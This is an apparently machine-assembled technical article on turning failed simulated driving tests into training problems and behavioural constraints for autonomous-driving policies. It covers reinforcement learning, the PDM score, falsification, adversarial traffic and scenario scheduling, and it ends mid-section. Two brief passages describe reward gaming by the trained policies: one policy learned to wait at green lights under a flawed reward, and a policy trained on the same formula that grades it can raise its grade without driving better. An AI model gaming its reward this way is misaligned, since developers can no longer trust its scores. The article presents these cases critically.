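# Training driving policies on the tests they failed: simulation scenarios as practice problems and constraints in reinforcement learning

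## Driving policies, simulated scenarios and failed tests

A driving policy is a learned function that maps what a vehicle senses to a planned path, or directly to steering and speed commands. Developers test policies in simulated traffic before using them on the road, and the policies fail some of these tests. Developers can record a failure only as a defect. They can also put the situation in which the policy failed back into training, so that the next version has practised it or has to satisfy a rule about it.

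A vehicle is passing a parked van at 4 metres per second (about 14 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out from behind the van, 6 metres ahead of the front bumper. The time to collision (TTC), the time until impact if both keep their current speed and direction, is 1.5 seconds. If the driving policy starts braking after half a second, the vehicle has 4 metres left and can stop one metre short of the pedestrian by slowing at about 2.7 m/s². If the policy waits a full second, the vehicle has 2 metres left and must slow at 8 m/s² to stop at the same point. After 1.5 seconds without braking, it hits her. The speed, half-second reaction and one-metre margin come from *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* by Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), who inserted hundreds of such pedestrians and parked vehicles into reconstructed street scenes. They treat 8 m/s² as the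 hardest braking their reference driver may use.

### What a policy takes in and puts out

Driving policies differ in their inputs and outputs. NAVSIM, a benchmark for policies that drive from sensor data, provides images from eight cameras, a laser scan of the surroundings, the vehicle's speed and acceleration, and a navigation command that amounts to left, straight or right. The policy returns a trajectory, a list of positions and headings for the next four seconds, and a separate controller works out the steering and acceleration needed to follow it (*NAVSIM*, 2024). ReCogDrive, one of the models that Luo and colleagues retrained, uses only one forward camera, a short history of its own positions and the command. Other policies set throttle and steering directly, or only choose between manoeuvres. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada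 and Kwon, 2025) found this whole range of outputs across about 100 studies.

Some policies use no cameras. In *Scaling Is All You Need* (2023), Harmel, Paras and colleagues at the robotaxi company Zoox gave theirs the positions of roads and other road users directly from the simulator. A policy that is given a pedestrian's position can't fail by overlooking her, so the simulation tests its decisions but not its perception.

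Most policies first learn by imitation. Developers collect pairs of an observation $o_i$ and what a human driver did next, $y_i$. They then adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$, the numerical weights of a neural network, to bring its outputs close to the human's:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i,\, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $L$ measures the mismatch. The weakness of this method is that small errors compound (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). A slight drift from the lane centre puts the vehicle where the human driver never was. The records contain little guidance for that position, so the next output is a bit worse, and eventually the vehicle may leave the road. Another gap is that the recordings Luo and colleagues used contained no events like the pedestrian behind the van, so they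 had to insert them.

Reinforcement learning drops the human answer and scores consequences. At each time step $t$ the policy receives the state of the scene, takes an action and gets a number $r_t$, the reward. Training looks for the parameters that maximise expected discounted reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is one run through a situation, $T$ is its last step, and the expectation is an average over the runs this policy would produce. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps per second, a penalty for a collision five seconds away counts about 60% as much as the same penalty now. The policy has to try actions to find out what rewards they bring, including actions that cause crashes, so this kind of training happens almost entirely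 in simulation.

The formula is general, and the reward makes it specific to driving. Harmel and colleagues reward progress along the route, penalize speeding and harsh acceleration, and end the run with a large penalty if the car collides or runs a red light. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) rewards only the share of the route completed, reduces that reward while the policy breaks a soft rule such as the speed limit, and stops the run at a collision. A more elaborate reward from earlier work had sometimes taught policies to wait at green lights, because it rewarded them for standing still at red and the light would soon turn red again.

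In practice, imitation comes first and reinforcement learning follows as one form of post-training, which is further training of a policy that can already drive. Harmel and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate 6,000 hours of driving in San Francisco, then ran 2.5 billion steps of reinforcement learning. The share of ten-second test segments in which the policy collided or left its route fell from 19.85% to 0.88%. That drop somewhat overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning, because their imitation policy was poor compared with earlier work, where plain imitation failed 3.64% of the time on a comparable set, and because they chose the final version by its score on the evaluation segments. Still, its failure rate was less than half that of the best earlier policy, which failed 2.45% of the time.

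### Scenarios and the two kinds of test

A scenario is a short simulated traffic situation with a road layout, a starting state, other road users and a rule for how they move. The van scenario needs a street, a parked van, a pedestrian with a walking speed and a departure time, and an approach for the ego vehicle, which the policy drives. Adding pass conditions, such as no collision and no leaving the road, makes the scenario a test, and a fixed collection of such tests is a test suite. nuPlan, a simulator built on about 1,300 hours of recorded driving, runs each scenario for 15 seconds. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) used a nuPlan suite of 280 scenarios on which a strong rule-based planner had done worst.

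In an open-loop test, the policy produces a plan from a recorded observation, and the tester judges the plan against the recording without executing the plan. In a closed-loop test, the simulator executes the policy's actions and updates the scene, and the policy has to continue from the resulting situation. For the van scenario, an open-loop tester would place the vehicle at a chosen distance from the van and check whether the planned path runs through the pedestrian. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives the whole approach, so if it arrives too fast, its own earlier actions are the cause.

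Open-loop and closed-loop results can disagree badly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven published systems on how far their plans strayed from a human's path and on their closed-loop score in CARLA, a simulator with game-engine graphics. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73, but the second-worst driving score, 37.72. Hydra-NeXt had a larger error, 0.92, and the best driving score, 65.89. Across all seven, the rank correlation was −0.36, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few systems. Part of the reason is that most recorded driving is uneventful. In nuScenes, a popular dataset, the car drives straight ahead in about three quarters of the scenes. *NAVSIM* cites a network that matched the best systems on path error using only the vehicle's own motion, with no camera input and so no way to detect pedestrians.

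Closed-loop tests must also specify how other road users behave. The simplest option is to replay the recording, so that the other vehicles do what they originally did, whatever the ego vehicle does. This can make a policy look worse or better than it is. If the ego vehicle stops for a pedestrian where the human driver did not need to, the car behind hits it, because that car did not brake in the recording. And if a recorded driver slowed to let the human merge, the gap opens for any policy, however aggressively it merges.

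The alternative is reactive traffic, usually vehicles that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from the gap to the car ahead. Hagedorn and colleagues point out that these cars don't respond to a vehicle in the next lane, even one that is trying to move over. When they replaced IDM with traffic learned from recordings, nearly all scores fell across 14 planners, though many planners did better in lane changes and turns. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested one fixed planner in both kinds of traffic and found that the rate of collisions with the ego vehicle was 2.33% under IDM and 1.45% under their learned traffic. The number of failures can therefore change even if the policy doesn't. According to Jaeger and colleagues, even the score for recorded human driving drops from 93.5 in nuPlan's replayed traffic to 80.3 in its reactive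 traffic, presumably because the human was responding to the original cars rather than the reactive ones.

It is less clear how much this matters for training. The policy in *PerlAD* (2026) improved as more of its training traffic reacted. But *DriveMLP* (2026) trained a small planner wholly in replayed traffic, and it still led the purely learned imitation-based planners on the reactive nuPlan tests it was entered for. nuPlan's designers left pedestrians and cyclists out of the reactive traffic because, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains, their behaviour is so hard to model. The simulated pedestrian in the van scenario therefore keeps walking, when a real one might jump back or freeze.

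### The PDM score

Many studies boil driving down to one number, the PDM score. The name comes from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that used the score to choose between candidate paths. NAVSIM takes the policy's four-second plan, moves the ego vehicle along it, moves everyone else as recorded, and computes for each scene

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

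*Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) defines the five terms as follows. The $TTC$ in the formula is a pass-or-fail score, not a number of seconds.

| Term | What earns the marks | Values | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| $NC$, no at-fault collision | 1 for no at-fault collision, ½ for one with a static object such as a traffic cone, otherwise 0 | 0, ½, 1 | multiplies |
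| $DAC$, drivable area | every corner of the vehicle stays on drivable ground | 0, 1 | multiplies |
| $EP$, ego progress | distance along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover | 0 to 1 | weight 5 |
| $TTC$, time to collision | projected time to collision stays above 0.9 seconds | 0, 1 | weight 5 |
| $C$, comfort | acceleration and jerk stay within set limits | 0, 1 | weight 2 |

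The late braker hits the pedestrian, so its $NC$ is 0, which makes its score 0. Suppose another policy stops in time, covers 60% of the reference distance and keeps its safety margin, but brakes too hard for the comfort limit. It gets (3 + 5 + 0)/12, or 0.67. With gentler braking it would get 0.83. If it brakes gently but comes within 0.9 seconds of impact, it gets 0.42. Human drivers average 94.8 out of 100 on NAVSIM's standard test scenes, and a policy that keeps its speed and heading constant averages 20.6. Each scene is scored before the scores are averaged, so putting the published averages of the five terms into the formula does not give the published score, as *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) notes.

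A second version of the benchmark extends the score with two more multiplied conditions, for driving direction and traffic lights, and adds lane keeping and another comfort term to the average, according to the formula in *SimWAM* (2026). It also gives full marks on any term where the human driver scored zero. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes a second stage, in which the policy plans again from artificially rendered views around plausible later positions, this time among reactive vehicles.

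The original PDM score falls between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. A simulator carries out the plan, but the policy plans only once and cannot revise, so the score measures one plan against a fixed future, as *S2Planner* (2026) explains. The score still predicts closed-loop results much better than path error does. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the PDM score and the driving score in CARLA across eight systems. That is a small sample, and the two rankings differed. SafeDrive, the most careful of the eight, came third on the PDM score but fifth in closed loop, where very slow driving is penalized. The collision term alone had a correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress. The PDM score is therefore decent evidence for ranking whole systems, but poor evidence about whether a given policy will stop for a given pedestrian.

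Researchers also use the score as a reward. Yang and colleagues list it among the common rewards for post-training, and *LaWanle* (2026) names AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1 as models trained with rule-based trajectory scores of this kind as rewards. When the same formula supplies both the reward and the final grade, training can sometimes raise a policy's grade without making it drive any better.

### Mending code and retraining a policy

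When software engineers find a fault, they routinely reproduce it, correct it, and keep the case as a regression test, which checks whether later versions still do what an earlier one did. Applied Intuition's *Progression, Regression, and Modular Testing* (2020) applies this routine to driving software made of separate modules. If a vehicle does not stop for a pedestrian, engineers switch off parts of the system until they find the code responsible. They limit each test to a narrow function, such as the logic for stop signs, and run the suite whenever somebody changes the code.

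Suppose the responsible branch reads "brake if a pedestrian is in the lane". A programmer can change it to "brake if a pedestrian is in the lane or walking towards it" without changing the code for merging onto a motorway. The programmer can also see which lines changed and look up what else relies on them. The change can still have side effects, and Applied Intuition concedes that tests of single modules become less useful as the modules depend more on one another.

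A neural policy has no such branch. The same weights that produce the late braking behind the van also produce the merge. A training step on the van scenario changes many of those weights in whatever direction raises $J$ there, which also shifts the outputs for other observations. Most of these shifts may be negligible, but nobody can tell from the weights which ones are not, and the policy might now crawl past every parked van. Developers can limit these changes. Luo and colleagues freeze ReCogDrive's vision-language network and train only the planner on top of it, though that planner still handles every situation the vehicle meets. Many methods add a penalty for straying from the earlier policy because, as Yang and colleagues explain, the policy can otherwise drift and lose skills it learned by imitation. Such a penalty limits how much the policy changes overall but doesn't guarantee that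 it can still merge correctly.

A neural policy has to be retested on the whole suite after every round of training, including the scenarios that seem unrelated to the change. Passing the old scenarios is direct evidence only of how the policy handles those scenarios.

A developer can treat the late braking behind the van as a situation to practise or as the basis for a rule. To practise it, the developer adds the scenario to the training set, and the policy drives it many times or imitates a reference driver who brakes in time. Later versions should then brake earlier. Under reinforcement learning, though, the collision is only one penalty in the reward, and enough progress elsewhere can outweigh it. The developer can instead set a rule that the policy must not hit a pedestrian who comes into view with 1.5 seconds to spare. This requires constrained training methods, which raise the reward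 only within that limit. The rule specifies 1.5 seconds because some collisions are unavoidable. At 4 metres per second, a pedestrian who appears 2 metres ahead is half a second away, and a driver with a half-second reaction time reaches her before the brakes come on. No amount of practice would prevent that collision, and no policy with that reaction time could satisfy a rule against it.

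## Turning one failure into a set of practice problems

A policy that drives the same van scenario thousands of times may learn to brake for that pedestrian at that moment and still hit one who steps out half a second later. Developers therefore turn the failure into many related problems. They find the failure, check that a better driver could have avoided it, reproduce it in simulation, vary it, and decide how much of the training to devote to the variants. The check has to come early, because a policy that practises unavoidable collisions can only learn to stay off such streets or to drive very slowly on them.

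### Where failures come from

Driving logs contain situations that are known to be possible because they have happened. World Engine, for example, mines logs for such situations. But ordinary logs contain hardly any crashes, so Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) used surveillance footage in *RCG*. They kept 144 scenarios from about 1,000 accident videos, leaving out poor footage, clips that began too late to show what led to the impact, and crashes that nobody could have avoided. Vision software had to estimate each vehicle's path from the video. The recorded crashes involved other drivers, so the developer still has to run the current policy in each reconstructed scene to find out whether it fails there too.

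Falsification means searching a simulator for a run that breaks a stated rule. To guide the search, engineers turn the rule into a number, the robustness value, which is positive when a run satisfies the rule and negative when it doesn't. If the rule is that the vehicle must stay more than half a metre from the pedestrian, the robustness of a run is the smallest distance between them minus 0.5 metres. A run in which the vehicle gets no closer to her than 1 metre scores 0.5, and one in which it gets as close as 0.6 metres scores 0.1. Both runs pass, but the second is closer to failing, so the search next tries walking speeds and departure times similar to those in that run.

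The search can adjust the scenario's parameters or train another road user to cause the crash. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. The attacking car had to make the cars behind it collide without crashing itself. In a single-lane column, the cross-entropy method, which keeps the most promising parameter settings and draws new ones near them, found about 528 failures per 1,000 samples, while an attacker trained by reinforcement learning found 104. On a multi-lane highway, the trained attacker found more failures, 155 to 118, but each of its simulations took 7.2 seconds instead of 2.2, so the parameter search still found about two and a half times as many failures per second of simulation. The cars under attack used adaptive cruise control and a lane-changing rule, and learned policies may fail in other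 ways.

Unlike a fixed set of parameters, adversarial traffic of this kind can respond to the ego vehicle during the run, but it can also cause collisions that aren't the planner's fault. In *CRASH*, Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024) trained one car to hit another on a simulated two-lane highway, and it succeeded in 97% of runs against a rule-based planner and 90% against a learned one. When the attacker always started behind its target, it quickly learned to speed up and ram it, which reveals little about the planner in front. Kulkarni and colleagues count every collision regardless of fault, which they list as a limitation.

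Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella (2024), in *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep the attacker from causing unfair collisions. The attacker's policy starts as a copy of the ego policy, and its vehicle begins every run in front of the ego vehicle. It earns reward for driving fast, keeping right, closing the gap and causing a collision. If the ego vehicle overtakes, the run ends, so the attacker can't ram it from behind. When the ego policy resumed training against this attacker, it learned to prevent the collisions. The mixed reward discourages unfair attacks but doesn't rule them out, so a developer still has to check each crash.

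Logs are therefore the most realistic source of failures, but the slowest to yield one for the current policy. A parameter search finds that policy's failures quickly, but only within the parameters somebody thought to vary. Trained attackers can produce manoeuvres that nobody thought of, including some that no driver would perform.

### Could a better driver have avoided it?

The simplest check compares the distance available with the distance a car needs to stop. At speed $v$, with reaction time $t_r$ and braking $a$, the car needs

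$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 8 m/s (about 29 km/h), the car travels 2.4 metres during a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and another 5.3 metres while braking at 6 m/s², so it needs about 7.7 metres to stop. If the pedestrian appears 10.4 metres ahead, at a time to collision (TTC) of 1.3 seconds, the car can stop with 2.7 metres to spare. If she appears 7.2 metres ahead, at a TTC of 0.9 seconds, the car is still moving at about 2.5 m/s when it reaches her.

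That second collision is unavoidable only if the car is already doing 8 m/s when the pedestrian appears. At 7 m/s it would have stopped in 6.2 metres, a metre short of her. The practice problem therefore has a solution only if the run begins early enough for the car to slow down before she appears. If it begins 30 metres before the van, the policy can learn to slow down beside a vehicle that might hide somebody. A developer who looks only at the last second would discard the problem as unsolvable.

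Whether the crash can be avoided also depends on the assumed driver. If the driver brakes at 8 m/s², the car needs only 6.4 metres to stop, so it doesn't reach the pedestrian at 7.2 metres. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) use this stronger braking in *ReactBench-AD*. They edited pedestrians and stationary cars into real camera images, between half a second and two seconds ahead of the vehicle, and had six recent driving models plan from the images. Some of these tests were impossible, because even a driver who brakes instantly at 8 m/s² when half a second from a stationary object can stop in time only from below 8 m/s. The models drove into the objects in most cases, including many where braking would have worked, and excluding the impossible tests barely changed the results.

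Braking is not the only way out, and Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, take steering into account as well. For two vehicles heading towards each other, they add up the shortest braking distances:

$$d_{\text{limit}} = \frac{v_1^2}{2a_1} + \frac{v_2^2}{2a_2}$$

If one vehicle is following another, the leader's braking distance reduces the gap the follower needs. When the gap is smaller than the limit, the method calculates how far the vehicles could move apart sideways before impact, which is $\frac{1}{2}a t^2$ for a sideways acceleration $a$ and remaining time $t$. With 4 m/s² and 0.9 seconds, this is 1.6 metres, perhaps enough to miss a pedestrian at the edge of the car's path. A moment counts as hopeless only if neither braking nor swerving would prevent the collision. Ruan and colleagues train their adversary to produce scenarios that are barely solvable but still make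 the policy crash.

Their calculation assumes an instant reaction and perfect braking, so some "solvable" scenarios would be impossible for any human driver. Reference-driver models use a lower standard, that of a careful and competent driver. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) has used one called NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict, which models when such a driver would react. Its successor, ReD, also models whether the driver then brakes, swerves or does both. According to Waymo, ReD can also model a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether, as the scenario with the pedestrian at 7.2 metres requires.

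*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) presents the driver model behind ReD and tests how human its behavior is by comparing it with measured brake reaction times, braking in real traffic, and people's responses in a driving simulator to an oncoming vehicle entering their lane. The researchers set the parameters by hand to fit the rear-end and oncoming conflicts, using the same values for both. The fit shows that one driver model can cover two quite different situations, but it is weaker evidence that the model would match people in conflicts it was not fitted to.

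Even an attentive driver cannot avoid every collision. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested NIEON, a model of an attentive driver, and Waymo's system in reconstructions of fatal collisions. Across 16 conflicts, NIEON removed 84% of the risk of serious injury and Waymo's system removed 93%. A test that allowed no injuries would have failed both. Waymo's scenario tests (described by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues) therefore include a reference model along with measures of collisions and serious injuries. The physical limit seems the better filter for training, since there is no harm in a policy that outdoes a careful human, but the human standard is easier to defend when deciding whether a failure counts against the policy.

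A third approach needs no model of a driver. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) builds on π-fuzz, a testing framework that compares pairs of starting states. A state $s'$ relaxes a state $s$ if every solution for $s$ also works in $s'$. Suppose traffic cones block the lane beside the van in $s$, and $s'$ is the same street without the cones. Any drive that avoids both the pedestrian and the cones will still avoid the pedestrian once the cones are gone. So if the policy stops in time with the cones there but hits her without them, the collision was avoidable, because the policy's drive in $s$ would also have worked in $s'$.

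The 2025 version applies the same idea to reward. A policy should earn at least as much in the easier state as in the harder one. Since rewards vary from run to run, the test runs the policy $N$ times from each state and reports a bug only if the policy earns less in the easier state in all $N$ pairs. With $N = 10$, a policy that did equally well in both states would fail the test by chance about once in a thousand tests. However, the test misses a large class of failures, those that occur in both states. A policy that hits the pedestrian with and without the cones does equally badly in both, so the test reports no bug.

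### Reproducing and varying the failure

A failure found in simulation is easy to reproduce if the developer has saved the starting state, the random seed and the exact version of the simulated road users. A failure from the road has to be reconstructed, which may leave out the danger. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) examines this problem in models that generate driving video. Human annotators watch the generated continuation of a recorded crash and label whether it still contains a collision. If it doesn't, they note what happened instead. The other road user may change course or fade from the picture, the ego vehicle may leave its prescribed path, or the scene may freeze. A policy could pass any of these scenarios without doing anything right. Before using a reconstruction, it makes sense to replay the original actions in it and confirm that the crash still happens.

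Theodoridis and colleagues avoid much of this by keeping the real image and changing only the pixels of the inserted object and its shadow. An ordinary object detector found the object in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images, so poor editing is unlikely to explain a driving model's failure to stop. For training, they made six hazardous variants of each of 1,957 recorded scenes, 11,742 in all, by inserting a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car at one of two times to impact. They made the same number of harmless variants with the object off to the side, because the model might otherwise have learned to brake whenever an image looked edited.

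Theodoridis and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning on these scenes, for a reason that applies to any hard practice problem. Their model, ReCogDrive, was originally trained with a method that makes several attempts at a scene and reinforces those that receive higher rewards than the others. If every attempt receives the same reward, the model learns nothing. They had an earlier, imitation-trained version make 32 attempts at each of 300 hazardous scenes. The rewards differed in only 26.3% of the scenes, and training would have reinforced a safe plan in only 1.3%. More practice would hardly have helped, because the model almost never produced a safe plan by chance.

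So they showed it what to do. Each target plan follows the recorded path but brakes steadily to stop one metre before the object, at

$$a = \min\left(\frac{v^2}{2\,\Delta s},\; 8\ \text{m/s}^2\right)$$

where $\Delta s$ is the distance to the stopping point. For the pedestrian who appears 10.4 metres ahead of a car at 8 m/s, this gives 3.4 m/s². The model trained on a mixture of hazardous, harmless and ordinary scenes, in equal parts, for just 276 update steps.

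With an object inserted, the share of safe plans was now 41.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the model had ignored the object, compared with 0.5 points before. For animals, which had not appeared in training, the gain was 28.1 points. On 308 unedited images of a stationary vehicle ahead, where only the reported speed of the ego vehicle was false, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. The PDM score on ordinary scenes fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. These results are good evidence that the model learned something general about blocked paths. However, the tests were open-loop, with one four-second plan per scene, and nearly half of the plans on the unedited images were still unsafe.

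Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPHINX* that developers should find out why a policy failed before varying obvious things like objects and distances, since two identical crashes can have different causes. One policy may respond to an irrelevant part of the image, while another may keep switching between steering left and right. SPHINX scores every frame of a drive on how much the decision depends on irrelevant parts of the image, how uncertain the commands are, and how abruptly they change. A vision-language model writes a diagnosis of the worst stretches, and a language model designs new scenarios to provoke the same fault. Filters then remove scenarios that the simulator cannot run, that break the laws of physics or the traffic rules, or that no longer show the fault. The traffic-rule filter is meant to exclude unavoidable collisions. It requires other vehicles to drive in the correct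 direction, which seems to conflict with the test category "wrong-way driver".

After retraining with SPHINX, four driving models completed between 86% and 93% of the test scenarios without an infraction, up from between 22% and 37%. They completed only 58% to 70% after retraining with scenarios from LLM-Attacker, an earlier generator that also uses language models. But Do and colleagues pooled the test scenarios from all the generators they compared, including SPHINX, so the models retrained with SPHINX may have had an advantage on the scenarios that came from it.

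Ruan and colleagues also pooled their test scenarios across generators, but they kept the training and test routes separate. For each of eight types of traffic situation, they trained the policy on eight routes and tested it on two others. Its collision rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2% after training on their own scenarios, and to 13.4% after training on those from another generator, ChatScene, although ChatScene's scenarios worked better for obstacles in the road. However, the policy received only four numbers, one of them a yes-or-no signal for a vehicle in front, and they fine-tuned it separately for each situation, which is easier than teaching one policy to handle all eight.

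### Practising against traffic that adapts

Any fixed set of variants gets easier as the policy improves, so closed-loop adversarial training (CAT, unrelated to Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing) keeps generating new ones. In a recorded traffic scene, it picks another vehicle as the adversary. A traffic-prediction network proposes plausible paths for that vehicle, and CAT selects the one that comes closest to a collision, based on the policy's recent drives through the scene. The policy trains against this path, and then CAT selects again. SEAL, a related method, also favours paths that force the policy's vehicle into harsh evasive moves, and its adversary can adjust during the run.

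Because both methods search for dangerous situations, they tend to choose aggressive and sometimes absurd manoeuvres. Stoler and colleagues replaced the selection rule with one based on real crashes, called real-world crash grounding (RCG). They trained a network to represent driving behaviour, first on a large set of ordinary driving and then on the 144 crash scenarios, so that unsafe manoeuvres lie close together in its representation. From 32 proposed paths, RCG keeps the six that come closest to the ego vehicle and chooses the one most like known unsafe driving. The table shows how policies trained with each method performed in seven test settings, two with unmodified recorded scenes and five with adversaries.

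| Training traffic | Crash (%) | Left the road (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 39.0 | 24.9 | 36.1 |
| CAT | 28.5 | 34.7 | 36.8 |
| CAT with RCG | 28.6 | 31.0 | 40.4 |
| SEAL | 31.3 | 28.9 | 39.8 |
| SEAL with RCG | 30.7 | 26.5 | 42.8 |

CAT cut crashes by more than ten percentage points, but off-road runs rose by nearly as much, so overall success hardly changed. The policies had learned to overreact. In one recorded scene, a SEAL-trained policy avoided a merging car by swerving into another car, and in a second scene it took a left turn so wide that it left the road. The policies trained with RCG handled both scenes.

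Stoler and colleagues report that RCG raised success by an average of 9.2% in relative terms, but the overall averages in the table rose by only 3.6 and 3.0 percentage points. The policies improved by staying on the road more often, while crash rates stayed about the same. Policies trained against more realistic adversaries seem to have learned to avoid collisions with less drastic maneuvers. None of the policies drove well, however. Even in the unmodified everyday scenes, the best completed only 55.5% of its runs.

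Training against adaptive traffic can also make a policy forget how to handle earlier attackers. In CRASH, the attacker and the ego policy took turns training for five rounds. When each trained only against the other's latest version, the final ego policy crashed in 20% of runs against the newest attacker but in about 60% against each of the four older ones. Kulkarni and colleagues then kept all the earlier attackers in a pool and drew from it at random, which lowered the average crash rate over all five attackers from 64% to 38%. Most of the drop came in the first round, and the fourth version of the policy did better than the fifth, with a crash rate of 33%. When they drew the stronger attackers more often, training did not lower the crash rate, which was 56% before and 58% after.

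The 38% crash rate is hard to interpret. Some of those crashes may have been unavoidable, since the attackers weren't trained to leave the ego car a way to avoid them. But the ego policy had practised against every attacker in the test, so its crash rate against a new one could well be higher. The simulation is a useful demonstration of forgetting, but it contained only two cars and eight starting arrangements, so its results are weak evidence about real traffic.

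### How often to practise

Once the problems exist, somebody has to decide how often the policy meets them. If it practises them too rarely, it won't improve on them, and if it practises them too often, it may get worse at everything else. Eniser and colleagues let the training process set the balance. Their method starts some training runs directly from states where the policy has failed, which saves it from having to reach those states by chance:

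1. Before training, generate a pool of 500 or 1,000 pairs of states, each with an easier and a harder member.
2. After every 2% of training, run the π-fuzz test on the whole pool and add the bug states to a collection $C$.
3. Start each training run from a random entry in $C$ with probability $p^*$, and from an ordinary starting state otherwise.
4. Update the policy with a standard reinforcement learning method.
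5. Recalculate $p^*$ from the rewards of recent runs.

The collection is a multiset, so the same state can appear in it more than once. A state that failed four tests has four entries and is four times as likely to come up as one that failed once, which directs practice to persistent problems. But the published algorithm never removes entries, so a state that failed tests early on keeps coming up after the policy has mastered it.

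The probability of starting from a bug state depends on how steady the rewards are. For $k$ recent runs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$,

$$p^* = \alpha(1-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\frac{|r_{i+1}-r_i|}{\max_j r_j}$$

$\Delta$ is the average size of the change in reward from one run to the next, as a share of the highest reward. The constant $\alpha$ caps the probability of starting a run from a bug state, and Eniser and colleagues usually set it to 0.5. If four runs have rewards of 8, 10, 9 and 10, then $\Delta$ is 0.13 and 43% of the next runs start from a bug state. If the rewards are 2, 10, 4 and 10, then $\Delta$ is 0.67 and the share drops to 17%. A policy with erratic results therefore spends more time on ordinary driving.

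Eniser and colleagues tried the method on six simple simulated tasks, with five training runs each, and compared policies that earned similar rewards. The method clearly reduced the number of bugs in a highway driving task and a lunar landing game. Improvements were mild in two grid-world games, and results were mixed for a walking robot and an intersection driving task. At the intersection, policies trained with the method had fewer bugs than those from standard training in one middle band of rewards, but more in the next band up. Training with bug states also produced high-reward policies slightly less often.

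Even the clear improvements don't show whether the policy got better at failures it had never practised, because the bug counts come from the same pool of states that supplied the practice runs. Eniser and colleagues warn about overfitting when a task has only a few bugs, because the policy then trains on the same few states repeatedly. They lowered $\alpha$ to 0.35 in one of the grid-world games for this reason. They also suspect that on difficult tasks a policy can forget the ordinary starting states while it practises the bugs, relearn them, and repeat the cycle.

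Luo and colleagues instead give a larger share of the training to the types of scenario that the policy fails more often. All these schemes assume that failures are the most useful thing to practise. *Lamarck's Driving School* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption by comparing ways of choosing scenarios. Every method started from the same 400 recorded scenes and had 300,000 training steps. Replaying the recorded scenes gave an overall score of 78.6 out of 100, an easy-to-hard course gave 79.8, and CAT gave 80.1. With five training runs per method and a spread of one to two points between runs, these three are too close to rank.

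A schedule that changed its emphasis over time did better, at 82.7. It began with dense traffic, moved on to smooth steering, fast interactions and difficult road layouts, and finished with calm driving at generous distances. Ye and colleagues found this schedule by having ten candidate mixes of scenarios compete over 12 generations, carrying over what the surviving policies had learned from each generation to the next. A filter rejected or corrected mixes that were physically impossible or gave the policy an unachievable task. The search took three million training steps, ten times as many as a single run. It also used feedback from 100 evaluation scenes that the other methods did not use, so the schedule's lead is partly due to extra information.

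On the second dataset, nuScenes, CAT's trade-off between crashing and leaving the road appears only faintly. Policies trained with CAT collided in 20.0% of the test scenes and left the road in 10.6%, compared with 22.2% and 9.4% for policies trained on replayed recordings. Both differences are smaller than the spread between training runs. Policies trained on the changing schedule collided about as often, in 21.9% of scenes, but left the road in only 5.3%, half the rate for CAT.

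## Writing a failed test as a constraint on behaviour

Practising variants makes a good reaction more likely but doesn't make it a requirement. To train a policy under a rule, a developer first has to write the rule, and a failed run supplies only part of it. The log of a collision contains positions, speeds and the moment of contact. The developer still has to decide how much room the car should have left, for how long, and on which other streets the rule applies.

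### The parts of a rule

Take the pedestrian from the stopping-distance example, who steps out 10.4 metres ahead of a car doing 8 m/s. Suppose the policy reacts after 0.7 seconds and hits her. The developer might write this rule:

| Part | Rule for the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Trigger | a pedestrian comes into view, walking into the car's path |
| Required behaviour | the front bumper stays short of the line she is walking along |
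| Tolerance | by at least 1 metre |
| Time window | for 3 seconds after she comes into view |
| Situations covered | dry streets with a 30 km/h limit, where she appears at least 10 metres ahead |

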